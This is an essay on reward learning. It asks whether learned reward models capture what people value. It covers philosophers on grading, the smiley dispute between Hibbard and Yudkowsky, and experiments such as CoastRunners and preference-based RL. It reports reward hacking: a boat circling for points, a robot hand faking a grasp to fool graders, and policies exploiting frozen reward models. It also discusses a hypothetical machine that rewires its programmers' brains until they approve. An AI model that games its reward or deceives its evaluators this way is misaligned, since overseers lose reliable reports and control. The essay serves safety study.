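# Whether learned reward models capture the thing we value or only a criterion for it

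## The thing valued, the criterion for it, and the learned score

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to the output of another system, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's movement. Developers train it on people's judgements of which outputs are better. They then use its scores to train the other system, called the policy, gradually shifting its behaviour towards higher scores.

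Developers turned to this method because few goals can be written as a formula. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, gives chess as the easy case, where a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position captures everything the player wants. Nobody can write such a rule for a helpful answer or a healthy patient, so developers fit a network to human choices and hope that its score rises and falls with what people care about.

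A learned reward model's score might track what people value, such as health, truth, or whether a program works, or it might track only the features they use to sort cases into good and bad. Those features usually accompany what people value, but not always. Philosophers were working on this distinction around 1950, before it came up in machine learning, and used fruit as an example.

### Grading apples

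The USDA's *Apple Grades & Standards* requires a U.S. Extra Fancy apple to be mature but not overripe, clean, fairly well formed, and free from decay, scab, freezing injury, broken skin and many other defects. For a dozen varieties, colour counts as well. In the copy of the rule that CustomsMobile publishes, a Red Delicious must show enough red on 66 percent of its skin to be Extra Fancy, 40 percent to be Fancy and 25 percent to be U.S. No. 1. The official text in the eCFR, the federal government's online code, refers graders to a folder of colour plates and does not count faded brown stripes as colour.

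Horticulture Innovation Australia's *Aussie Apple Quality Specifications* says that taste and crunch bring buyers back, and that growers should meet standards for sugar and firmness to make the apples good to eat. The experience of eating the apple is the valued object, the thing people actually care about. Redness, size, and sugar and firmness readings are criteria, the features or rules people use to sort apples into better and worse.

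The philosopher J. O. Urmson, in *On Grading* (1950), took sorting things into grades as a model for evaluation in general. A grader who puts an apple in the top class relies on features that anyone can check. But calling the apple top-class differs from reporting those features, because the grade ranks it above other apples. A person could accept every fact about the apple's skin and still ask whether those were the right facts to grade by.

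R. M. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), separated the meaning of "good" from the criteria for applying it. If "a good strawberry" simply meant a strawberry that is sweet, juicy, firm, red and large, nobody could commend a strawberry for its sweetness, since "it is good because it is sweet" would only repeat itself. People do meaningfully commend strawberries this way. Hare concluded that "good" has the same function for strawberries as for cars, while the criteria change with the kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* summarizes that function as prescribing choice. "X is a good F" directs someone who is choosing an F towards X, and it also takes on descriptive content where people agree on standards for Fs. Agreement can go so far that "good" no longer commends. In the New Zealand Gazette's *Fruit Grading Standards* of 1935, "Good" is an official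 apple grade that comes third, after "Extra fancy" and "Fancy".

Peter Geach disagreed with Hare about a great deal, but in *Good and Evil* (1956) he also tied the meaning of "good" to the kind of thing being described. If one person sees that a distant object is red and another sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They can't learn that it is a good car in this way, because things are good as cars or as apples, and a quality that makes a car good may be useless in an apple.

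### Making a thing good, and showing that it is

Hare's strawberry list mixes two kinds of feature. Sweetness is part of what makes a strawberry good to eat, while redness is mostly a sign that it is ripe. One way to tell them apart is to imagine changing only that feature. Sweetening a bland strawberry would improve it, but painting it red would not.

Georg Henrik von Wright distinguishes the criterion from the thing valued more carefully in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, from his Gifford Lectures, using the example of a carving knife. A man says that one knife is better than another because it is sharper. That sharpness causes a smoother cut is a matter of fact, and it may not hold for every material. The link between "smoother" and "better" is of a different kind. Given that the man wants his slices as smooth as possible, the knife that cuts more smoothly simply is the better knife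 for his purpose. If the sharper knife tore the meat, his judgement would be false.

Von Wright applied the distinction between criteria and symptoms to tests of skill. Timing a runner over a distance measures what running well consists in. Measuring his body and watching him move gives only symptoms, and a judgement based on them can always be mistaken. A brilliant record at medical school is also a symptom, since a doctor's goodness depends in the end on curing the sick. People cannot agree about some tests. A high score on an intelligence test might be what intelligence consists in, or it might be a sign of it. There is similar uncertainty about a grader's approval of a chatbot's answer. Approval is close to the whole point when the answer is a joke, but it is at best a symptom of a good answer when the question is about the dose of a medicine.

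People can treat a symptom as the real thing for a long time. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 85/2004* (2004) records that under the previous rules the main criterion of an apple's maturity was a minimum size, so small sweet apples were presumably failing a test of ripeness. It also points to newer methods of measuring firmness and sugar. A later version of the standard sets the usual minimum at 60 millimetres but accepts apples down to 50 if their sugar reaches 10.5 degrees Brix.

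### From the valued object to the score

A criterion stands in for the thing people value, and a reward model adds two more steps. Graders apply the criterion case by case and record each judgement as a label, usually that one output is better than another. Training then turns the labels into a network that scores new cases. Something can be lost at each step, from choosing the criterion to training the network.

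The criterion may leave out part of what people want, as the colour rule leaves out flavour. It may also rest on a symptom of the thing valued, in which case it works only while the two occur together. Or the criterion may never have been written down. Developers often just ask graders which output is better, and the criterion is then whatever influences the graders' choices, including tacit knowledge and habits they would not defend.

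Applying a criterion is a separate task from defining it. Michigan State University's *Apple Grader's Manual* gives practical interpretations of the federal grades and is meant to be posted on the packinghouse wall. The federal rule still allows 10 percent of the apples in a lot to fail the grade, to account for ordinary variation in grading and handling. Random errors like these do limited harm to a learned score, because a network trained on many labels averages them out and can become more consistent than any single grader, but averaging does not remove a mistake that most graders share.

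Von Wright argued that people who choose an instrument for a purpose choose the one they *judge* to be better, and that this judgement may be wrong. He also described a man who prefers a knife because it belonged to his grandfather. That man is expressing a liking and makes no claim about how well the knife cuts. The label "A over B" is the same whether A serves the purpose better, the grader wrongly thought so, or the grader just liked A.

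In the last step, from labels to score, the network fits whatever features predict the labels. If an orchard photographs its best apples in the morning and the rest in the afternoon, a network could reproduce every grade from the colour of the light, and the labels would contain no evidence against it. This flexibility is also the main reason for hope, because a learned criterion can depend on very many features at once and so might recover much of the valued object that no rule had captured. A simple measure, a quantity that someone defines by hand from one or a few features, such as the percentage of red skin, leaves out what experienced graders know but never wrote down.

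The apple example has so far assumed that grading leaves the apples unchanged, but training a policy against a score changes what is being graded. A proxy is whatever someone optimises in place of the valued object. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A grower who earns more for redder fruit has a reason to plant redder strains, whatever they taste like, which weakens the old link between colour and ripeness. In machine learning, reward hacking is when a policy obtains a high score in a way that fails to serve the valued object. Van Roy illustrates this with King Midas, who asks for everything he touches to turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter as a result. How badly a proxy fails may depend on optimisation pressure, meaning how far the policy has moved from its starting behaviour in search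 of a higher score. Researchers have studied this question both experimentally and formally.

### Training on pairs

Reward models mostly learn from comparisons, and von Wright's example of knives suggests a reason. He noted that "smooth" is vague, and a demanding judge may call rough what another calls smooth, but "smoother" is not vague in that way. Similarly, two graders who cannot agree on whether an answer is good may still agree on which of two answers is better.

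To get from comparisons to numbers, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952; Van Roy calls it the logit choice model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If outputs A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a probability of one half that a grader picks A. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, that probability is about 0.73. In training, the network scores both outputs in each pair, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the grader's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the grader picked A and 1.31 if the grader picked B. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to lower the total loss over all pairs, which raises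 the scores of outputs that graders chose and lowers the scores of those they didn't.

The formula uses only the difference r(A) − r(B). Adding 100 to both scores, making them 102.0 and 101.0, leaves the probability at 0.73 and the loss unchanged. So a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself and does not show that an answer is good. An answer can win every comparison and still be bad if the answers it was compared with were worse.

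The labels constrain the scores even less when graders compare only answers to the same question, as they commonly do with chatbots. A reward model could then add 100 to the score of every answer about cooking and nothing to any answer about tax, and it would fit the labels equally well. This is a numerical version of Geach's point, since the comparisons establish which answer is better as an answer to its question but set up no common scale of goodness across questions. The labels also don't directly determine scores for outputs unlike any that graders compared. The network still scores those outputs, but only by extrapolating.

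Under the formula, the size of the gap between two scores reflects how consistently graders preferred one output, not how much better that output is. In an invented example, 95 percent of graders prefer a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with a spelling mistake, while only 60 percent notice a wrong dose and prefer the right one. The best-fitting gaps are then 2.94 for the spelling and 0.41 for the dose. If the two effects simply add, the model gives the well-spelled answer with the wrong dose a 93 percent chance of beating the misspelled answer with the right one. The model favors the well-spelled answer because the spelling mistake is easier to see, even though every grader may care far more about the dose.

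### What a reward signal stands for

A learned reward can be understood in two ways. It can define success, as in chess, so that a higher total is a better result by definition. Or it can be evidence of a value that lies elsewhere, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a temperature. In the simplest version of the second reading, the reward r equals the true value θ plus some error ε, and a sensible agent uses r to estimate θ. The difference matters a great deal in practice, because an agent that treats the reward as success gains by tampering with the signal, while one that treats it as evidence would only make that evidence less reliable. As long as the second agent is unsure about θ, it also has reason to avoid steps it cannot undo.

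People who train reward models would probably choose the second reading, since they know that graders err. Yet standard reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by reward, implements the first. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) address the same gap from philosophy. They distinguish the standard that applies to an action from the features of the situation that bear on the action. They argue that a reward most resembles goodness "in a respect", as smoking is good for the pleasure and bad for the lungs. They find it strange that the usual set-up allows for only one respect.

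*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues, works out the evidence reading by treating the reward a designer writes down as an observation about the reward the designer wants. It assumes that designers pick a written reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. The probability that a designer whose true reward is w would write the proxy w̃ is therefore proportional to exp(βV). Here V is how well a robot following w̃ does in the training environment, as measured by w, and β is how reliably the designer chooses. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w, given w̃.

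Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that crosses terrain to reach a target. The designer writes a reward with grass and dirt in mind but forgets lava, which the training maps do not contain. The designer would have written this same proxy reward whether the true reward made lava disastrous or harmless, so the proxy carries no information about lava, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as it was at the start. If a new map contains lava, a robot that takes the proxy literally may walk across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot considers a range of possible true rewards that fit the evidence and picks the route with the least bad worst case across them, which mostly takes it around the lava.

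This treats the written reward with about the right amount of trust, but the robot needs a range of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and a reasonably accurate model of how designers make mistakes. Its caution can also make it avoid safe shortcuts. Treating a signal as evidence protects against errors in the signal, but not against a hidden value that is itself wrong. A toy problem from Abel and colleagues, discussed by Knoks and Slavkovik, shows this. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is right, killing earns 3 if killing is right, and the agent may ask a companion first. If a wrong act earns nothing and asking carries no penalty, then with even odds asking is worth 2.0 on average, against 1.5 for killing at once and 0.5 for baking at once. So the agent asks, which looks sensible. But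 if the answer is "kill", it kills, and by the model's own standard it has acted rightly.

For any particular reward, there are four things to find out: what people valued, what criterion produced the labels, what the score tracked (both on the outputs that graders compared and on those the policy later produced), and how people discovered any difference between the score and what they valued. The last is harder than it looks because developers commonly check a reward model against labels held out of training, and even a perfect result confirms only that the model predicts the labels. A network that predicts every grader's verdict on redness has learned about redness, but finding out about flavour takes evidence that did not come from the graders, such as a tasting panel's verdicts.

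## A happiness recogniser trained on smiles: the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky

Bill Hibbard, a visualization researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early proposal to steer a machine by a learned score. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) asked how people could live safely alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves. He rejected fixed laws like Isaac Asimov's laws for fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and he could imagine a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He wanted instead to give machines values, which he called emotions, that would reinforce good behaviour as the machines learned.

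Hibbard proposed first building fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. The trained recogniser would then be permanently built into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness rewards them and unhappiness punishes them. The recogniser is a reward model, and the more intelligent machine is its policy. People value happiness, but the criterion is how happy someone looks and sounds. The system was hypothetical, so nobody could measure what its score tracked, and the dispute relied entirely on argument.

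Hibbard himself warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might score higher if unhappy people died. He wanted machines to act like a mother who gives her energy to whichever child needs it. He also wanted them to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and to use those predictions as values.

In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning, because the world would change, especially under the influence of intelligent machines. The new recogniser would be rewarded when the humans it currently recognised agreed with it about who is human and who is happy. A separate process would learn how to act, and its reward would be whatever the recogniser counted as human happiness. Hibbard gave long-term happiness a heavy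 weight, to avoid immediate pleasure that leads to later misery. He also suggested counting dead people as maximally unhappy, so that killing unhappy people would not increase the reward.

### Many concepts fit the same smiles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the plan would end in catastrophe. In *Magical Categories* (2008), he imagines a training set with three smiles marked positive and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked negative. The machine later becomes superintelligent and able to build things molecule by molecule, and it encounters a tiny molecular smiley face. A rule that counts only smiling people fits every label, but so does a rule that also counts the smiley, because the training set contained no smileys. If the machine has learned the broader rule, it can get far more reward by filling the galaxy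 with smileys than by pleasing people.

He supports this by counting the possible concepts. A 256 × 256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, each either black or white, so the number of possible images is 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. A concept here is any way of sorting all those images into "smile" and "not a smile". Sorting them takes one yes-or-no choice per image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

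If images had only 2 × 2 pixels, there would be 16 images and 2^16 = 65,536 concepts. Each image a grader labels halves the number of concepts that fit the labels, so 2^6 = 64 remain after 10 labels. Any given unlabelled image is a smile under exactly 32 of those 64. With the large images, 2^(2^65,536 − n) concepts remain after n labels, and any given unlabelled image is a smile under exactly half of them, whether n is a hundred or a billion.

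Labels alone therefore never determine how a learner classifies a new case. As Yudkowsky himself says, that also depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some concepts to others that fit the labels equally well. The same count applies to networks that read handwritten digits, and these mostly classify new digits as people expect. So the count shows only that the machine could learn the smiley concept, not that it would. Whether it does depends on how closely its bias matches the human one, and critics have since cited image models and language models as evidence that the match can be good.

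Yudkowsky illustrates a bad match with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of empty forest, and it then classifies another 100 photos perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The extra photos came from the same batch, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

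Yudkowsky calls this a parable that may or may not be fact, and says he never found an original source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation on the website gwern.net, collects versions that contradict one another. In some, the photos of tanks were taken in sunny weather, and in others the clue is the time of day or how the film was developed. The investigation concludes that the events probably never happened and traces the story to a question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The story shows clearly how a network could learn the wrong feature, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

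### Cases the old labels could not cover

Anyone who saw a molecular smiley would say that it was not a happy person, and developers who thought of it in time could add it to the training set as a negative example. People would find it harder to judge Yudkowsky's example of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support became the subject of a long legal fight.

Suppose a machine learned to tell living people from dead people using pictures of ancient Greece. More pictures of the same kind would not help it decide whether switching off Terri Schiavo's life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was kept breathing by life support after losing much of their brain, so nobody sorting the pictures had to ask which aspects of being alive matter morally. Because those considerations never influenced the labels, a learner could not recover them from the labels.

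This differs from a gap in the data because graders already have an answer about smileys and were just never asked for it, whereas people had to work out an answer in Schiavo's case, and they disagreed. The old graders' criterion would not settle her case even if a network reproduced it perfectly. Hibbard's 2004 design handles this better than his original one, because a recogniser that keeps learning could learn people's verdict once they had argued the matter through. But the machine would have to wait for that verdict before acting, and Hibbard's description gives it no particular reason to do so.

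### Smiles without happiness

In his other objection, Yudkowsky assumes that the training works perfectly, so the machine counts as a smile exactly what Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies of them. The recogniser is right to count these as smiles, but a smile is what von Wright called a symptom, and the machine can now produce it without making anyone happy.

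People also smile when they are unhappy. *Computers excel at identifying smiles of frustration* (Edwards, 2012) describes an MIT study in which people filled in a long form that deleted itself when they pressed Submit. Ninety percent of them smiled in frustration, but when the researchers asked people to *act* frustrated, 90 percent did not smile. A grader who labelled every smiling face as happy would have mislabelled most of the people whose forms were deleted.

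The same study gives Hibbard some support, because the researchers trained computers that recognised frustrated smiles better than humans did. Unlike ordinary graders, the researchers knew whether a lost form or a video of a cute baby had caused each smile. But even a more accurate recogniser detects only expressions of happiness. Adding voices and body language makes happiness harder for a person to fake, but a machine that can reshape faces could presumably change those too.

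Yudkowsky thought human agreement was open to the same objection. In an email of 12 June 2006, he replaced the smileys with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" "Magical Categories" describes a machine that mass-produces things that resemble programmers and call hydrogen atoms happy, since hydrogen atoms are easy to make. The 2004 design takes agreement only from those it currently recognises as human, but it is still vulnerable because it has to learn that recognition too. If it came to accept the speakers as people, their approval would confirm the error.

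### Could a superintelligence mistake a smiley for a face?

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, argued that the smiley scenario contradicts itself because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks can learn that difference. In his view, a network that confuses tanks with weather has failed at intelligence, and it makes little sense to assume the same failure in a system that succeeds at everything else.

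Hibbard had given a fuller account in an email of May 2003, after Yudkowsky suggested that the machine would replace people with tiny mannequins. He answered that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and acts on that model. He wrote that a baby loves its mother for simple things like warmth, milk and smiles, and that these grow into a rich set of values about her. He added that the happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

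This is a good answer to the claim that a value learned from signs must always remain a value for signs, because people seem to be counterexamples. It is less clear that a machine trained on the same signs would develop the same way. Hibbard himself says in the 2004 paper that evolution gave human brains prior biases that make their learning efficient. A baby's attachment to its mother may depend on biases that no one knows how to build into a machine.

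Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a smiling human, but said the real question was which of them it would classify as positive. As an invented example, suppose a recogniser gives a smiling woman 0.95 and a molecular smiley 0.97. It distinguishes the two but scores the smiley higher. Making the policy more intelligent would only help it find more things that score 0.97. Yudkowsky also reversed the tank story, so that a developer who wanted a weather detector used the same photos and labels and was dismayed when the network learned to detect tanks.

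This rejoinder succeeds against the 2001 design. In that design, simple machines learn the standard and people then freeze it, so the later machine's intelligence never improves it. The later machine could predict exactly how horrified people would be, but the prediction would not change its score. The better it could distinguish smiles from happiness, the more precisely it could pursue smiles.

Hibbard argued in an email of 5 June 2006 that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, recognisers would be more accurate than people. But accuracy on human faces doesn't determine how a recogniser scores a molecular smiley. In his reply the next day, Yudkowsky pointed out that a machine too weak to make such smileys is never corrected about them. When it can make them in vast numbers, their combined score outweighs the penalty from its makers' frowns.

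The rejoinder is weaker against the 2004 design. In an email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard repudiated his earlier statement that recognition should be hard-wired, though he was not sure that hard-wiring would inevitably fail. He accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that the aim should be to "classify in the same way humans do". He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with humans would learn the human consensus, and almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not a human. In this design intelligence does improve the standard, because a better learner predicts human verdicts better, including verdicts on things people have never seen. The remaining difficulty is whether the reward follows those verdicts or any signal that the system takes for agreement, such as the chirping speakers, and the two men could not find out because neither had specified a learning algorithm.

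Yudkowsky's distinction also shows only that intelligence does not rule out a galaxy of smileys. It gives no reason to expect a recogniser to score smileys above happy people, as happens in his scenario. A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) retells the story and concludes only that raw cognitive power does not in itself prevent this outcome, which is about as much as the distinction supports.

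### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, took Hibbard's side and named the scenario the "Smiley Tiling Berserker". He asked why the machine could not contain checking code to compare its motivation code with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but had warned that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore replied that a machine required to consult the programmers before acting would have to consult them about the rewiring too. In a longer version published by the IEET, he accused Yudkowsky of assuming that the machine ranks efficiency above everything else. He argued that the scenario disappears if designers rank efficiency lower.

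Loosemore is right that a duty to ask first differs from a goal of hearing "yes". If the programmers can only veto plans, the machine gains nothing by making them say yes. But this protection depends on the machine classifying brain surgery as something to ask about and counting only the answers of people it hasn't altered. The machine has to learn those categories too, though they are probably easier to learn than happiness.

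Loosemore's more ambitious argument was that the scenario assumes a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the machine never doubts a conclusion once it has reached one. He argued that a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities can be wrong and that its design may contain errors, so it should suspect its reasoning had gone wrong when its programmers protested. He predicted that a machine built on the doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safer. He preferred systems that balance many weak constraints at once, as he thought human brains do, so that no single faulty goal could dominate.

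A comment in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* distinguishes doubt about beliefs from doubt about goals. A machine can be quite unsure whether its plan will produce smileys while being certain that smileys are what counts. The programmers' protest is good evidence that they built the wrong machine, but a machine that treats its score as the definition of success gains nothing by acting on that evidence. The lava-avoiding robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doubts its written reward, but only because they designed it to. Loosemore's cautious machine is therefore possible, but its designers would have to build in doubt about its goal, because knowing that its reasoning can fail would not be enough to produce that doubt.

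## Rewards learned from short video clips, compared with game scores

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about a machine that nobody had built. In the main experiments that followed, from 2016 to 2022, researchers studied similar questions in video games and simulated robots, where a program computes the true score and anyone can watch what the policy does. The reward models were tiny by later standards, some with only two layers of 64 units, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of reward models in 2026. But because the models were small and the true scores were known, it is unusually easy to trace how each failure happened.

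### A boat that never finished its race

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained a policy on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The policy found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

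People valued finishing the race quickly, but the criterion was a simple measure that usually accompanies it, because a boat that follows the course hits targets on the way. DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a problem with reward shaping, which means rewarding a policy for steps towards a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, every position has a potential Φ, and a move earns the change in potential. A boat that goes from A to B to C and back to A then earns

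(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

so it gains nothing by circling. The CoastRunners targets paid out again on every lap.

Anyone who watched the boat could see the problem. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it. But it also warned that a reward computed by a neural network could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal.

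### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the score with a network trained on human comparisons. A person watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one, called a tie, or said they couldn't tell. The network scored each moment of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula compared the two totals. While the policy trained on the network's current scores, people compared new clips of its behaviour and the network retrained on their answers.

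With this method, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. Christiano and colleagues saw no clear way to write a reward for this behaviour by hand, but a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to define or perform one. They also trained another simulated robot to move forward on one leg, using 800 comparisons, and a policy in the racing game Enduro to stay level with other cars, using about 1,300. They gave the feedback on all three behaviours themselves and judged the results by watching them.

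"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" measured success more precisely on tasks that already had a reward function. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. With a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels worked better than labels computed from the true reward, apparently because the instructions told graders to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Results on Atari games were more mixed. Policies trained on computed labels came close to ordinary training on Pong but never matched it on Breakout.

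On these existing tasks, the contractors compared clips using written criteria. For the one-legged robot's ordinary task, they had to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further right, with height as the tiebreaker. They also had to judge only what they saw in the clip. Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, because torque is not visible in a video and so could not influence the contractors' labels.

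### A hand between the camera and the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot trained to grasp objects. It instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The graders' criterion, that the robot should hold the object, was sound, but they applied it wrongly when labeling because the picture did not show the gap between the hand and the object. Even a network that reproduced their labels perfectly would therefore have rewarded the false grasp.

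OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, which they can do without any intention to deceive. If a real grasp and a false one look alike on screen, they earn the same labels, and the false one may well be easier to learn. More graders watching the same video would not help, because they would make the same mistake. A second camera might have revealed the gap, though a policy can still earn approval despite failures that the available cameras don't show.

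### Rising predictions and falling game scores

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined clip comparisons with recordings of expert play on nine Atari games. In most runs, a program labelled the clips according to the game score, so the labels contained no human errors. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new policy from scratch against it.

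Policies trained with a finished reward model did not score significantly better in any game than policies trained while the reward model was still learning, and they scored much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the policies exploited loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. Later experiments with text measured how this kind of gap grows as a policy is optimised harder against a reward model.

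Ibarz and colleagues identified two weaknesses that remained even when the labels were correct. A label records which clip earned more points but not how many more, so a comparison of 10 points with 11 gets the same label as a comparison of 10 with 100. The reward models also tracked the game score less closely over short intervals, and in some games a policy could exploit slightly mistimed rewards. The same models mostly tracked the game score well on the play of the policies trained alongside them, especially over longer stretches.

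Collecting new labels during training closed the loopholes. Once a policy began to use a loophole often, clips of it appeared in the comparisons, lost, and received lower scores. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, although performance also dropped temporarily in some other runs, especially when the labels contained errors. Christiano and colleagues had found something similar in Pong. When they collected labels only at the start, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless volleys.

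These results support Hibbard's 2004 move from a fixed recogniser to one that keeps learning. They also mean that a good result from the whole procedure is not evidence that the final network is safe to optimise without further correction, because people or a program corrected it throughout.

Human labels introduced other problems. In Montezuma's Revenge, the grader punished deaths, which the game score does not, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the grader cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile because the restart gave an easy hit. Ibarz and colleagues counted both as departures from the true reward, which they defined as the game score. But CoastRunners shows that a game score can itself be a poor measure of good play, so the grader may have been right to punish deaths. Dropping the ball is clearer evidence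 of failure, since it neither improves the score nor fits any sensible idea of playing well.

Ibarz and colleagues also compared training on learned rewards with training directly on the game score, using the same algorithm. Agents trained on the learned reward scored higher in two of the nine games, Pong (19 against 11) and Private Eye (about 52,000 against 42,500). They scored far lower in Seaquest (500 against 12,400), partly because comparisons between clips did not show how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. The test favours training on the game score, because labels covered less than 1 percent of the policy's experience.

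### High accuracy on held-out pairs

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied why a learned reward can fail even with plenty of correct labels. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a formula for its true reward. To get varied behaviour, they added different amounts of random movement to an expert policy and made 324 recordings, which gave 52,326 possible pairs. They used the formula to label every pair, then trained a network to predict the labels.

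The network was tested on pairs from 60 separate recordings, and a policy was then trained on its scores. Another policy was trained on the true reward for comparison.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

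The policies failed despite raising the learned score. In every task, the network gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the policy trained on the true reward, although the second policy was better. In the reaching task, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4.

In the reaching task, the policy folded the arm up and spun it. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied, but the network also received irrelevant inputs, including the arm's angles and rotation speed. In the recordings, faster rotation went with slightly higher reward, so the network learned to reward speed a little. Suppose, for example, that it adds 0.01 points per unit of speed. If speeds in the recordings differ by at most 5 units, this changes a comparison by at most 0.05 points, and testing on held-out pairs would barely reveal the error. But a policy that spins at 1,000 units would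 gain 10 points. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance improved drastically.

Removing the irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding, because the main error there involved a relevant one. Most recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, positive in front and negative behind. The true reward falls as the distance |d| grows, as in the rule −|d|, but the network learned something closer to −d. Both rules score a spoon at 0.1 above one at 0.3. For a spoon behind the mouth at −0.2, −|d| gives −0.2, but −d gives +0.2, which is higher than the 0 it gives at the mouth. So the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it.

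The held-out recordings could hardly reveal this mistake, because most of them also showed the spoon in front. The network in the tank story passed its first test for the same reason, but Tien and colleagues' experiment actually took place. It also illustrates Yudkowsky's argument that many concepts can fit the same labels.

The learned reward failed on the scratching task even when the network had every relevant fact, no irrelevant inputs and no label errors. More data and a larger network did not solve the problem. Performance rose drastically only when the researchers added an input that directly showed whether the robot had scratched the itch. This suggests that a flexible network won't always learn a complicated criterion from data that contain the facts needed to compute it, although these networks were very small.

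Leaving out a relevant input can also cause failure. When the reward network for the feeding task could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3 percent to 4.0 percent. The robot could have done the task without observing the food, since a policy trained on the true reward did so 99 percent of the time.

High accuracy on held-out pairs therefore does not show which feature a network has learned, at least when those pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. Accuracy is still somewhat informative, since it rose slightly in the reaching task when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs. But when they simulated graders who made errors, some networks with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse policies than networks that had trained on less data and reached 98.5 percent. A more revealing test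 would include behaviour from a policy trained on the learned score. Comparing the spinning arm with a successful reach would have exposed the error.

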